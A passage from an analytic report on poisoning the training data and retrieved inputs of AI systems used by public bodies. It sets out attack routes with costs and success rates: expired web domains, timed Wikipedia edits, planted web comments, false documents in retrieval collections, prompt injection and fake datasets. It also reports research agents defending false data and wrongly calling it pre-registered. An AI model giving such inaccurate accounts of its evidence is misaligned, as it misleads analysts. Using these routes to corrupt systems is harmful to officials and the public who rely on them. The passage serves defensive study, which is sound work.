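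The agent study does not settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters more. When Hu and colleagues lowered the poison rate in their dataset of 100 billion tokens, the number of poisoned documents fell in proportion, so that test cannot separate the two effects. They also used 50,000 documents with the rare trigger in datasets of three sizes, and the 32-attempt success rates were 0.6% for the small model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the large one. If the number mattered more, the rates should have been similar, whereas if the share mattered more, the small model should have had the highest rate because it had the least clean data. With one run per model, the differences may be mostly chance.

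Graf and colleagues' results allow a better comparison, because they trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter. At a poison rate of 0.01%, their model with 65 million parameters was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. The model with 709 million parameters was trained on about 280,000 at a rate of 0.001%, and the shift was 11.1 points. When each model's data contained ten times as much poison, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. Other pairs of models match less closely, but the number of poisoned tokens predicts the shift measured before instruction tuning better than their share of the training data does.

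That is surprising for a preference with no trigger, since the web has plenty of honest text about Boeing and Airbus. One possible reason is that the researchers tested each pretrained model in the same format as its poison, and the format may have worked a little like a trigger. Another could be that the larger models are better at learning.

For general damage to a model, share probably does matter. Halder and colleagues trained models on text with random corruption and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality followed a power law:

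$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Both constants rose with model size, so large models were not safer at the same poison rate. The experiments changed the rate within a fixed amount of data, so they also do not show whether the share of poisoned text or its absolute amount matters. But this kind of poison has no trigger to set it apart from the clean text, which counteracts it throughout training. An attacker who wants to make a whole model worse would therefore probably need more false text as the dataset grows.

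## Can an outsider get false data into a training set?

A few hundred false documents may be enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model, but only if a developer collects and keeps them. The London delegates thought attackers would usually fail at this step, because trusted sources tend to be hard to change and many people check them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023; final version 2024), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues noted that many earlier researchers had assumed an attacker could alter the data, and asked whether anyone could do so in practice. They described weaknesses in lists of web pictures and in copies of Wikipedia.

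### Pictures behind expired web addresses

Many image models learn from collections of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the makers of these collections publish a list of web addresses and captions rather than the pictures themselves, and each developer downloads the pictures. The list stays fixed, but a domain's owner can change the pictures at the listed addresses. When an owner stops paying for a domain, anyone can buy it and control the pictures at every listed address on it.

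Carlini and colleagues checked ten such datasets and found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the pictures in each. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 of 408 million pictures. Older lists had a larger share of pictures on expired domains, with 6.5% in PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, compared with 0.7% in LAION-400M, which dates from 2021. New lists were vulnerable too, because domains can expire while a list is being compiled. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, a buyer with $1,000 could have taken control of 0.1% of its pictures.

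To find out whether developers still used these lists, the researchers bought a few expired domains from each and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 of LAION-400M's pictures, or 0.00025%, and training a model on the altered set. The attack made the model put a chosen picture into the wrong class 60% of the time. The buyer of a domain cannot change the captions, but in this test changing the pictures was enough. A police force that builds an image-recognition system on such a model could inherit the fault even if nobody tampered with the force's own files.

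The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file changes. A developer who has the original hashes can discard any picture that no longer matches. Two of the ten datasets already came with hashes, but nearly all the tools for downloading those datasets didn't check them. The makers of six more added hashes after the researchers warned them, and the researchers built a checking option into the most popular download tool. But the check also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized or re-encoded. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million still matched, so a developer who discarded every mismatch would lose 1.8 million pictures, most of them probably harmless. Three large lists that came out after the researchers first released their findings had no hashes.

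Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used this method. They found one domain that had changed hands and now served different pictures, but its new owner was only showing advertisements.

### Wikipedia edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia is closer to the kind of source the London delegates had in mind, since volunteers watch it constantly and usually undo vandalism within minutes. Developers, however, train on complete copies of the site, called snapshots, which Wikipedia makes twice a month, rather than on the live site. If a false edit is on the page when the copying software reaches it, the edit stays in that snapshot even after a volunteer removes it from the site.

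The software that made Wikipedia's snapshots copied articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate to within half an hour when it would reach a given article. They combined these estimates with 18 months of records of how quickly volunteers undid edits, and calculated that at least 6.5% of well-timed false edits would end up in the English snapshot. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledged that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on offenders would hinder an attacker. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, which matters to a government whose assistant works in a smaller language.

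The 6.5% figure is the average chance, across all Wikipedia articles, that a false edit gets into a snapshot. To poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, an attacker would have to tamper with every article. Hershkovitz seems to misread the figure, writing that attackers can poison 6% to 7% of Wikipedia's text in a snapshot and that this measurably contaminates major training sets. Placing 250 false passages is a more realistic aim, and would take about 3,800 edits at a 6.5% success rate.

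Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, used the 6.5% figure to argue that an attacker could control 0.1% of a model's pretraining data. They put Wikipedia's share of one pretraining dataset at 4.3%, and 6.5% of that is about 0.28%. The argument assumes that the attacker edits every article, and it also depends on how much of the data comes from Wikipedia. In the more recent Dolma 3, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents, and the same calculation gives 0.004%. Some developers repeat Wikipedia's text during training because they value its quality, which would give false edits more influence than this share suggests.

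Wikipedia could copy articles into each snapshot in random order, or hold the snapshot back for a day and apply volunteers' corrections before releasing it. Volunteers undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind the site, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

### Comments on other people's web pages

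The simplest way to reach a pretraining set is to publish a website and wait for a developer to collect it, and the Russian-linked Pravda network may already be doing this. Graf and colleagues studied a less obvious route in July 2026. Many websites let readers post comments, so an attacker can add text to pages that belong to other people. The researchers split the chance that a planted comment reaches a training set into three parts:

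$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{comments}) \times P(\text{extracted} \mid \text{comments}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{extracted})$$

The first term is the chance that a page has comments. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the pretraining text for many language models.

The second term is the chance that a comment survives when software strips a page down to plain text. To avoid posting anything on real sites, the researchers replaced existing comments in the archived pages with planted ones of about 38 words each. The software kept 71.9% of them.

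The third term covers the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Rules about length, repetition and stray symbols let through 28.8% of the pages, a check for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality test kept 47.1% of the remainder. Together that is 5.5%. Multiplying the three terms gives the chance for a page picked at random:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013 = 0.13\%$$

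An attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts (250/0.0013) to get into the training set the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor. Graf and colleagues consider this achievable with automated commenting.

Most of those attempts would be on pages that have no comments. If the attacker skipped these pages, each comment would have about a 4% chance of inclusion (0.719 × 0.055), and 250 inclusions would take only about 6,300 comments. But in a larger sample of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% (84,429) accepted posts from people without an account. Spam filters and human moderators, which the estimate leaves out, would also delete many of the comments before anyone archived the page.

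The comments are also very short. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment contained about 420,000 tokens, while 250 comments of 38 words contain roughly 12,500. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the training set, and would have to post more than 200,000 to get that many included.

Graf and colleagues had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived the filters, but the survival rate did not improve significantly. The filters judge whole pages, so the wording of one comment probably makes little difference.

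Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training. This removes crude backdoors much more reliably than it removes opinions. When the researchers rewrote poisoned pages this way, random characters of the kind used in gibberish attacks survived in only 1.2% of them, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

Buying advertisements did not work as a way to insert false data. An advertiser can buy space on thousands of sites at once, but the advertisements normally load only when a browser opens the page, after Common Crawl has made its copy. The researchers found more than a million advertising slots in the archive but no text advertisements. Even when they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, a crawler could not extract the advertisers' text.

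These estimates come from one public archive and one public set of filters, and a large AI company may collect and filter the web differently. For web text, they still contradict the London delegates' first reason. An outsider can change the source, although most of what they add will not reach the model.

### Does a planted opinion survive later training?

Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one of two rival companies in their models, and instruction tuning removed most of it. They tried three formats for the poisoned text: a transcript between a user and an assistant, a question and answer with short labels, and the same text without labels. The unlabelled version looks most like an ordinary comment and would be the hardest for a filter to detect.

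The table shows how many percentage points a poison rate of 0.1% added to the model's preference for the attacker's choice, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Transcript, before tuning | Transcript, after | Question and answer, after | Unlabelled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +8.1 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +4.6 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +4.2 | +2.0 |
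| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 |

Before tuning, the other two formats worked about as well as the transcript at every size. After tuning, the unlabelled text had no visible effect on the two largest models. The remaining effects of two or three points may be partly chance, because each score is based on only 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies.

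A poison rate of 0.1% is also higher than an attacker could plausibly reach by posting comments. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the attacker would need about a million short comments in the training set, and would have to post some 26 million to get that many in. A rate of 0.001% would take about 260,000 posted comments, which an automated campaign might manage. At that rate, tuning cut the shift in the largest model from 11.2 points to 2.3.

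Hu and colleagues found the opposite in their agents. The planted command still worked after clean training, and it worked better in larger models. With the ordinary trigger, the command's success rate in their largest model over 32 attempts was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on preferences and 92.7% after practice on tasks.

The difference may depend partly on what the later training covers. Instruction tuning uses ordinary questions and answers, so it can change how a model answers a question about aircraft makers. It is unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger, so it probably doesn't discourage the planted command. But this can't fully explain the difference, because Hu and colleagues' sample conversations also contained the trigger and had almost no effect after tuning.

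The form of the poison may matter more. Hu and colleagues succeeded with documents that stated a rule as a fact, whereas Graf and colleagues planted example answers for the model to imitate, which are closer to the sample conversations that failed. Zhang and colleagues' results complicate this explanation, because they also planted sample conversations, which favoured one product over another or stated a false fact, and the bias persisted. With a poison rate of 0.1%, it survived both instruction tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear pattern by size. Zhang and colleagues used different tuning data from Graf and colleagues and gave their largest model less pretraining for its size, so the way a model is trained probably matters as well.

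None of this fully explains why size had opposite effects. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain rare associations better. Larger models may also learn more from the same tuning examples. If both are true, a larger model would keep a planted rule that tuning doesn't affect but lose a planted opinion that tuning does affect. The experiments also differed in design. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, while Graf and colleagues gave larger models more. Graf and colleagues also tested their models in the poison's format before tuning and in a new chat format afterwards, so some of the apparent fading may come from the change of format. A fair comparison would require planting a rule and an opinion in the same models and tuning them in the same way.

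### Labellers, data vendors and model repositories

A public body's own training data may never have been on the web, but outsiders can still reach it through the companies and workers who help prepare it. There is much less evidence for these routes.

Many organisations pay outside workers to label their data. Hershkovitz cites research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which 25% to 35% of survey responses looked suspicious or unreliable. From this he infers that a coordinated 3% to 5% of labellers could significantly alter a model, but most of the unreliable workers were probably careless or in a hurry. The best direct evidence comes from one of Grosse and colleagues' respondents, who reported sabotage by a partner company's labellers.

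Asking several people to label each record helps a good deal. Suppose that 5% of labellers are dishonest, three people chosen at random label each record, and the majority decides. The chance that at least two of the three are dishonest is:

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

With a single labeller per record, the chance would be 5%. However, the protection depends on choosing labellers at random. On some platforms, workers pick their own tasks, so a small group could choose the same records and outvote everyone else.

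Officials have warned about bought datasets, but there is little evidence of attacks through them. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency announced joint guidance on the security of AI data (NSA, 2025). According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the guidance covers both of the weaknesses Carlini and colleagues found, and tells buyers to check where data came from and to make vendors verify its integrity. Another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), lists expired domains among the risks from outside suppliers. Hershkovitz warns that one compromised data broker could sell the same distorted data to many customers, but none of his four main cases involves such a sale. The guidance also recommends digital signatures, which prove who supplied a file and that nobody has changed it since,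 but not that the vendor's data was true in the first place.

Researchers have shown that an attacker can put a bad model in a shared repository, a website from which anyone can download trained models. In the PoisonGPT case, which Hershkovitz describes, they uploaded a doctored model under a name that resembled a legitimate one. The case does not show that a public body would choose that model over the original. Altering a finished model's parameters is not strictly data poisoning, because the training data stay the same, but a council that downloads and fine-tunes the model could still end up with a backdoor.

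### Insiders and the people in the files

Employees and contractors don't need any of these routes, because they already work with the records. There is plenty of evidence that insiders falsify official data, as in the American police forces, but those officers were not trying to influence a model. Hershkovitz argues that an intelligence service could place agents in a foreign laboratory or with a contractor to insert poisoned data. This is plausible, since spies have long recruited people with access to files, but the argument is only about what a service could do. Insiders also need to change very little, as with the bribed caseworker's eleven labels.

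People who deal with a public body also write part of its training data, since their tax returns, benefit claims and licence applications may later become training examples. There is evidence for this route from spam filters, which learn from messages that outsiders send. The 2008 attack exploited this. Evidence is lacking for benefits or tax models and, judging by the arithmetic, lying on forms is probably a poor way to poison one.

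In the benefits example, 30 of 200 claims of one type were fraudulent, and the model sent the whole type for checks because its rate was at least 10%. Suppose a gang adds m false claims of this type and caseworkers catch a share d of them. The gang succeeds if the recorded rate falls below 10%:

$$\frac{30 + dm}{200 + m} < 0.10 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m > \frac{10}{0.10 - d} \quad \text{if } d < 0.10$$

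If the caseworkers catch 5% of the false claims, the gang needs to file more than 200. If they catch 10% or more, no number of claims is enough, because each new batch adds too many frauds to the record. The model already sends every claim of this type to a caseworker, so the gang would have to get more than nine in ten of its false claims past a check. Accomplices who filed honest claims would do better, but they would all have to qualify for the benefit.

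### How exposed each kind of system is

The London delegates' low rating is most plausible for scoring models trained on closed administrative records. A stranger can't edit a benefits office's case files without breaking into its computers, and someone who had broken in could approve a payment directly instead of waiting for the next retraining. Claimants can supply false facts, but they can't set the labels the model learns from. The risk rises if the office buys outside data or pays contractors to do the labelling.

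The low rating is least justified for assistants built on large language models. Anyone can add to the web text that the assistants' suppliers collect, and a public body can neither see nor control that text. An attacker would find it harder to get enough malicious text through the filters and to plant something that later training does not remove. If the body fine-tunes the assistant on its own staff's letters, those letters are as hard for an outsider to reach as the case files.

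An outsider may be able to reach part of the training data for a system that recognises faces or objects. Outsiders have no access to a police force's own photographs, but the underlying model may have been trained on images downloaded from a public list of web addresses. The force then depends on the supplier to have checked the hashes of those images.

Tools that sort public submissions are unusual because outsiders write nearly all the text the tools learn from. An organised campaign can send thousands of messages, all of which may enter the next training set. If staff read each message and record whether it supports or opposes a proposal, the campaign controls the wording but not the labels. But some consultation forms ask people to tick "support" or "oppose", and if an agency used those ticks as labels, the campaign would control the labels too.

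## What can be corrupted after training is over?

A benefits office can give people wrong answers even if its model was trained on flawless data. The finished model keeps taking in new material, such as guidance pages, datasets and letters from the public, and anyone who can falsify that material can change the results. The attacker doesn't have to get past a developer's filters or wait for the next retraining.

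### How an assistant finds its answer

Suppose a claimant asks the office's chatbot whether students can get help with rent. The software has already split the office's documents into short passages and turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. It now turns the question into an embedding too, and gives every passage a score:

$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T_i)\big)$$

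Q is the question and T_i is passage i. The functions f_Q and f_T convert them to embeddings, and Sim measures how alike two embeddings are. The software keeps the k passages with the highest scores, where k may be only five or ten. Many systems then apply a reranker, a second model that compares each passage with the question more closely and keeps the best ones. The language model then answers the question based on the remaining passages.

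A false passage can enter wherever someone can add or edit documents. According to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), it succeeds only if it scores high enough to reach the model and then leads the model to the attacker's answer. The scores measure relevance, so a false passage can score as well as a true one. A large collection gives little protection, because most of it never reaches the model.

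### Five texts among 2.7 million

Zou and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this kind of attack, which targets models that answer from retrieved documents (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). For each target question, the attacker chose a wrong answer and added five false texts to a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones. The attacker could not read the collection or try out the model. The model still gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions, although the five texts made up about 0.0002% of the collection. Rewording the questions and screening for unnatural text were not enough to stop the attack.

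The attacker has to know roughly what people will ask. That is easy with a public body, because thousands of people ask it how to replace a card or appeal against a fine.

The later study *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that attacks like this one work only if the false texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. If the software retrieves five passages and two hold correct answers, the attacker must supply the other three. This is harder on a subject that the office has covered in many pages than on one it has neglected.

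An ordinary reranker also helps. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, repeated the attack on 500 questions with a small open-weight model, and it succeeded 72.6% of the time. Adding a reranker trained only on honest documents cut this to 34.8% or 31.6%, depending on the reranker. The success rate of a newer attack, which uses a single false document per question, fell from 85.8% to 7% or less. The researchers then designed a stronger attack that reversed much of this reduction. Their test system answered only 33.4% of questions correctly without any attack or reranker, so the exact figures may not apply to a better system.

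Rerankers worked even better against prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions for the model instead of false claims. They cut the attack's success rate from 67.2% to less than 5%. A document with plausible false claims is harder to filter out because it looks like the ones the system is supposed to find.

### One false report among true records

Newer assistants, often called research agents, search many times before they answer, so in principle they could notice when one document contradicts the others. *DRNOISE* (2026), a set of 100 tasks published in July, tests whether they do.

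One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No genuine document names the supplier, so the agent has to work it out from certificates, schedules and arrival records. Two separate chains of records lead to the same answer. The researchers ran each task twice, and the only change to the collection for the second run was an added ordinary-looking document that names the wrong supplier.

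The table gives percentages averaged over three runs. The last column is the share of tasks in which the agent switched to the false answer when given the false document, counting only tasks it solved without the document.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
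| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

GPT-5.4 always found at least one of the true records as well as the false report. But it stopped searching sooner, after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and retrieved a complete chain of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. In a few cases it gave the false answer even after retrieving records that refuted it.

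Telling GPT-5.4 to verify what it found raised its score from 12 to 28 out of 100. More specific instructions, which warned it to distinguish summaries from underlying records, raised the score to 64 or 67, but whoever wrote them knew what kind of attack to expect. Of the tasks it had previously solved, the agent switched to the false answer in 84% when the claim appeared to come from a trade publication, and still did so in 54% when it appeared to come from a hesitant, anonymous forum post.

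The tasks favour the attacker, because the model has to piece the true answer together from several records, while a false one can be stated in a sentence. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a report that stated the true answer directly, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63. When they gave it all the relevant records at once, so it didn't have to search, it scored 91 despite the false report. A public body can apply this result by stating a rule plainly on one page, since an assistant is less likely to get that wrong than a rule it has to assemble from a rent table, a date and a list of exceptions.

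A second study from the same month found a similar weakness in longer reports. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave 100 research tasks to two open-source agents, each running on three different models. None of the reports reached the false conclusion the researchers had prepared when there were no false documents, but an average of 54.7% did when there was one. Adding up to four more had little effect. Documents styled as research papers misled the agents most often (61%), and those styled as social media posts least often (37.5%).

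Google's commercial agent, Gemini Deep Research, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one false document and 54% when given three. The figure was 8% when the documents came from obscure institutions. Zhu and colleagues gave Gemini the documents directly because they couldn't alter its web search, so the test does not show how often Gemini would have found them by itself.

The researchers had kept only documents that five models had all judged false when checking them one at a time with access to a search engine. The agents' mistakes therefore can't be explained by lies too subtle for a model to detect. Asking the agent to verify its evidence, or having a second agent check the finished report, helped some models a lot and others hardly at all. With both measures together, between 15% and 62% of reports contained the false conclusion, compared with 60% to 76% without them.

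### Closed collections and the open web

The US government promises that its chatbot, America.gov, will answer only from official websites. This prevents most outsiders from tampering with its sources, because changing a page on a ministry's site takes a password, an accomplice or a security flaw. By contrast, an assistant that searches the open web may retrieve anything that anyone has published, including the propaganda sites that some chatbots have cited. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) covers an even easier target, the pages on popular sites where users write the text.

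A closed collection can still contain false statements. Old guidance may stay online after the rules change, and an assistant that retrieves it will give a wrong answer even if no one has attacked it. Employees and contractors who maintain the pages can also add false statements. Some official sites publish comments from the public. The federal site Regulations.gov carries tens of thousands of comments on a single tax proposal, and a rule that admitted every government web address would admit those comments unless the operator excluded them.

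Closing a document collection does not protect against a false document already in it. The DRNOISE agents searched a fixed collection with no access to the live web, and one bad document was still enough to mislead them.

### Research agents that fetch false data

Analysts increasingly ask an AI agent to find a dataset, run the statistics and write up the result. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, asked whether an outsider could steer such work by corrupting public data. Their attacker copies a genuine dataset, alters the copy and uploads it to a site where researchers share data. The analyst is honest, nobody has tampered with the agent, and the attacker has no contact with either.

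The researchers chose five topics, including immigration and birth rates in Europe, the safety of driverless cars in California, and police traffic stops in Philadelphia. A government analyst might be asked to study several of them. Each topic had two false versions that pointed in opposite directions. The genuine Philadelphia records ended in mid-2018, and one false version continued them to the end of 2024 with an invented trend in stops of Black drivers. To avoid misleading anyone, the researchers kept the files in private areas of four data-sharing sites and made them look public to the agents.

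They tested three agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) with three wordings of each request, none of which mentioned a particular dataset. With five repetitions, that made 450 runs:

$$3 \text{ agents} \times 5 \text{ topics} \times 2 \text{ directions} \times 3 \text{ wordings} \times 5 = 450$$

The agents downloaded the false dataset in 84% of runs. The false findings reached the final report without a caveat in 49.6% of runs, and with a caveat or partial warning in another 9.8%. The attack worked about equally well in both directions, so the attacker could choose the conclusion. Gemini CLI reported the false findings without a caveat in 62% of its runs, Claude Code in 55% and Codex in 31%.

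The agents flagged a problem in only 6% of runs (27 out of 450), and in 23 of those they attributed it to an honest error. A more critical request lowered the share of reports with a false conclusion from 61% to 27% but did not reliably improve detection. Instead, the agents downloaded the false data less often or set them aside as unsuited to the question. Some agents defended the false data. One wrongly described a false dataset as pre-registered, meaning that its makers had published their plan in advance. Others criticised the genuine dataset, apparently because the notes supplied with the false one did.

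An official who checked such a report in the usual way might find nothing wrong, because the calculations would be correct and rerunning the code would give the same result. If two departments used similar agents, both might fetch the same false file and appear to confirm each other's findings.

Gyevnár and colleagues call this "indirect data poisoning", but it counts as input corruption here because the agents' models have already been trained. It would be poisoning in the strict sense if a department trained its own forecasting model on the downloaded file.

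The researchers then had the agents audit each dataset before using it. The agents looked for credible papers that cited the dataset, checked its popularity, searched for statistical oddities, compared it with related data and considered whether someone might have manipulated it. In 150 runs with the audit, no false finding reached a report without a caveat or warning, though with that sample size the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%. The agents also rejected genuine datasets in three runs. The strongest warning signs were inconsistencies with related datasets and simple anomalies, such as impossible values. An attacker who expected an audit could take more care to avoid both, which the researchers did not test.

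Two features of the experiment may have made the attack look easier than it would be in practice. The researchers told the agents to start with a search tool that covered the sites holding the false files, although the agents still had to pick those files from many results. The topics were contested social questions, where a surprising result seems less suspicious than it would in physics.

### Floods of public comments

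An agency that invites the public to comment on a proposal can't restrict its sources to official ones. Outsiders write all the input, and the agency usually has no easy way to check who they are.

People were abusing this openness long before chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed new rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. By the deadline it had received almost 22 million comments, of which about 6% were unique. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) cites the New York attorney general's finding that 9.3 million used false identities, more than 7 million of them from one submitter. On nine occasions, over 75,000 comments arrived in the same second.

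The article concludes that such floods are not a crisis for US rulemaking. The main reason, according to Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay written when ChatGPT was new, is that federal agencies look for facts and arguments in comments and generally may not treat them as votes. A million copies of one complaint should therefore count for little more than one copy. The essay warns that AI could weaken this protection by rewording the same point each time, which would defeat software that groups comments by similar text. When the essay appeared, Regulations.gov limited automated submissions to 500 an hour. At that rate, 22 million comments would take five years, but 20,000 would take less than two days.

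The number of comments may matter more to a board of local politicians. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against charging fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan, while an agenda item usually gets a handful of comments. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished as Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, found that a company called CiviClick had generated the emails through its platform. CiviClick advertises AI help with writing, but the article says nobody knows how the campaign used AI, so the evidence doesn't fully support the headline.

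The agency contacted about 175 of the senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had sent nothing. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the agency did not definitively conclude that AI had written the emails. Five replies are too few to show how common false names were. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%, and people whose names had been misused may have been more or less likely to reply than others. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had approached more than half a million people. If so, 20,000 messages would be a response rate of about 4%, which real people could have produced by approving a prepared letter.

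Insiders at the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. But the board was under other pressure too. The consultant behind the campaign pointed out that almost 40 local governments had opposed the plan, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty in court. The majority was two, so one changed vote would have produced a tie, and no one can rule out that the emails decided the outcome.

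Tax officials have received AI-written comments on a larger scale. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a 2023 proposal on digital assets that drew 44,821 comments. Some commenters said they had used AI, and others complained that "spam" would bury their concerns. A proposal on clean hydrogen drew 29,989 comments, many based on templates from interest groups. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) said it had no way to identify comments written with AI. It has software that finds near-duplicates but has used it for only about five proposals, partly because setting it up can take longer than sorting by hand. The volume of comments did not substantially delay either rule, though officials said they had enough staff at the time.

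Most consultations probably attract nothing of the kind. The Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, ran all 144 comments from two recent FCC proceedings through an AI detector. Its post *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that the detector classed 131 as fully human and only two as fully AI-generated. Both proceedings were technical and mainly attracted companies and trade groups, so a campaign had little reason to flood them. Detectors also make mistakes, and the institute had an AI model write the post.

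### When software reads the comments

A flood of comments misleads human readers in the same way whether or not the agency uses AI, but it attacks an AI system only if software sorts the comments. Lee reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Transportation use such software. The IRS has no such tool, so the floods of comments it received affected only people.

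Suppose that 1,000 people comment on a proposal and 600 support it. A campaign then sends 2,000 comments against it. A tool that classifies every comment correctly will report that support has fallen from 60% to 20%. If the 2,000 comments are identical and the tool counts duplicates only once, support remains at about 60%. If an AI model has worded each one differently, the tool may count them all. An accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because the tool has labelled every comment correctly.

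A tool that summarises comments by theme could also mislead officials if a campaign makes one point in hundreds of different wordings. The summary may present that point as the public's chief concern and leave out a single engineer's letter about a fault in the proposal. Federal agencies have to consider significant comments, and a person who read every comment would at least have seen the letter.

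Comments can also contain instructions aimed at the software. In a retrieval system, a reranker filters out most such text because it has little to do with the question. A tool that sorts comments has to read every one, so it lacks this protection.

### How input corruption compares with poisoning

The table compares corrupting a finished system's input with poisoning a language model's pretraining data.

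| | Input corruption | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One to five documents for a chosen question | About 250 documents for a simple backdoor, after most attempts have failed to reach the training set |
| Speed | Takes effect when the system next reads the material | Takes effect after the next training, possibly months later |
| Visibility | The false document remains available to inspect | The model's parameters contain no readable trace |
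| Reversal | Delete the document | Retrain or replace the model |
| Reach | Systems that read that document | Every system built on the model |

Corrupting a system's inputs suits most attackers who want to influence a particular answer soon, while poisoning training data suits those who want to reach many public bodies at once or plant a backdoor.

Being able to inspect a false document helps only if somebody does. An assistant that links to its sources lets users check them, and a public body that records which passages its software retrieved can trace every answer that relied on a bad one. Without that record, the body could delete the document but would not know whom it had misinformed.

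Deleting a document doesn't undo what people have done because of it, such as a claimant missing a deadline or a board voting. A report based on false data can also remain after the data is deleted, and Gyevnár and colleagues warn that later agents may take such a report as evidence that the dataset is sound. If the false page was on the open web, a developer may have copied it for pretraining before anyone removed it, and the next model may learn from it.

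## Has anyone done it outside the laboratory?

In an experiment, researchers know which records they falsified and can compare the poisoned model with a clean one. Outside the laboratory, investigators usually have only a model's answers and a suspicion about where they came from. To confirm a case of data poisoning, they would need to show that somebody wanted to influence a model, that false material reached its training data, and that the model behaves differently because of it. They would also need separate evidence that this harmed anyone.

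Four cases outside the laboratory are close enough to compare. Pravda is a network of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes millions of articles but has hardly any readers. In 2023 RT, a Russian state broadcaster, ran an article that one large language model can reproduce almost word for word. Chinese newspapers print articles scripted by the state, and many copies have ended up in training data. The fourth case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

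| Case | Intent to influence a model | Material in training data | Changed behaviour | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Probable | In a public archive that developers use, but not traced to any model | Chatbots have cited it after searching the web; no effect through training shown | Not measured |
| RT article | No evidence | Almost certain, for one model | The model can complete the article; effect on ordinary answers untested | Not measured |
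| Chinese state-scripted news | No evidence | Certain for an open dataset, very likely for commercial models | Shown in an experiment on an open-weight model | Not measured |
| Tay | Yes | Yes, as users' messages | Yes | Offensive public posts |

Only Tay meets all four tests, and it belonged to a company, not a public body. Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter in March 2016, and it was supposed to learn from its conversations. Within a day, users who wanted to corrupt it got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. But Tay would also repeat a sentence on request, which takes no learning, so poisoning explains only some of what it posted.

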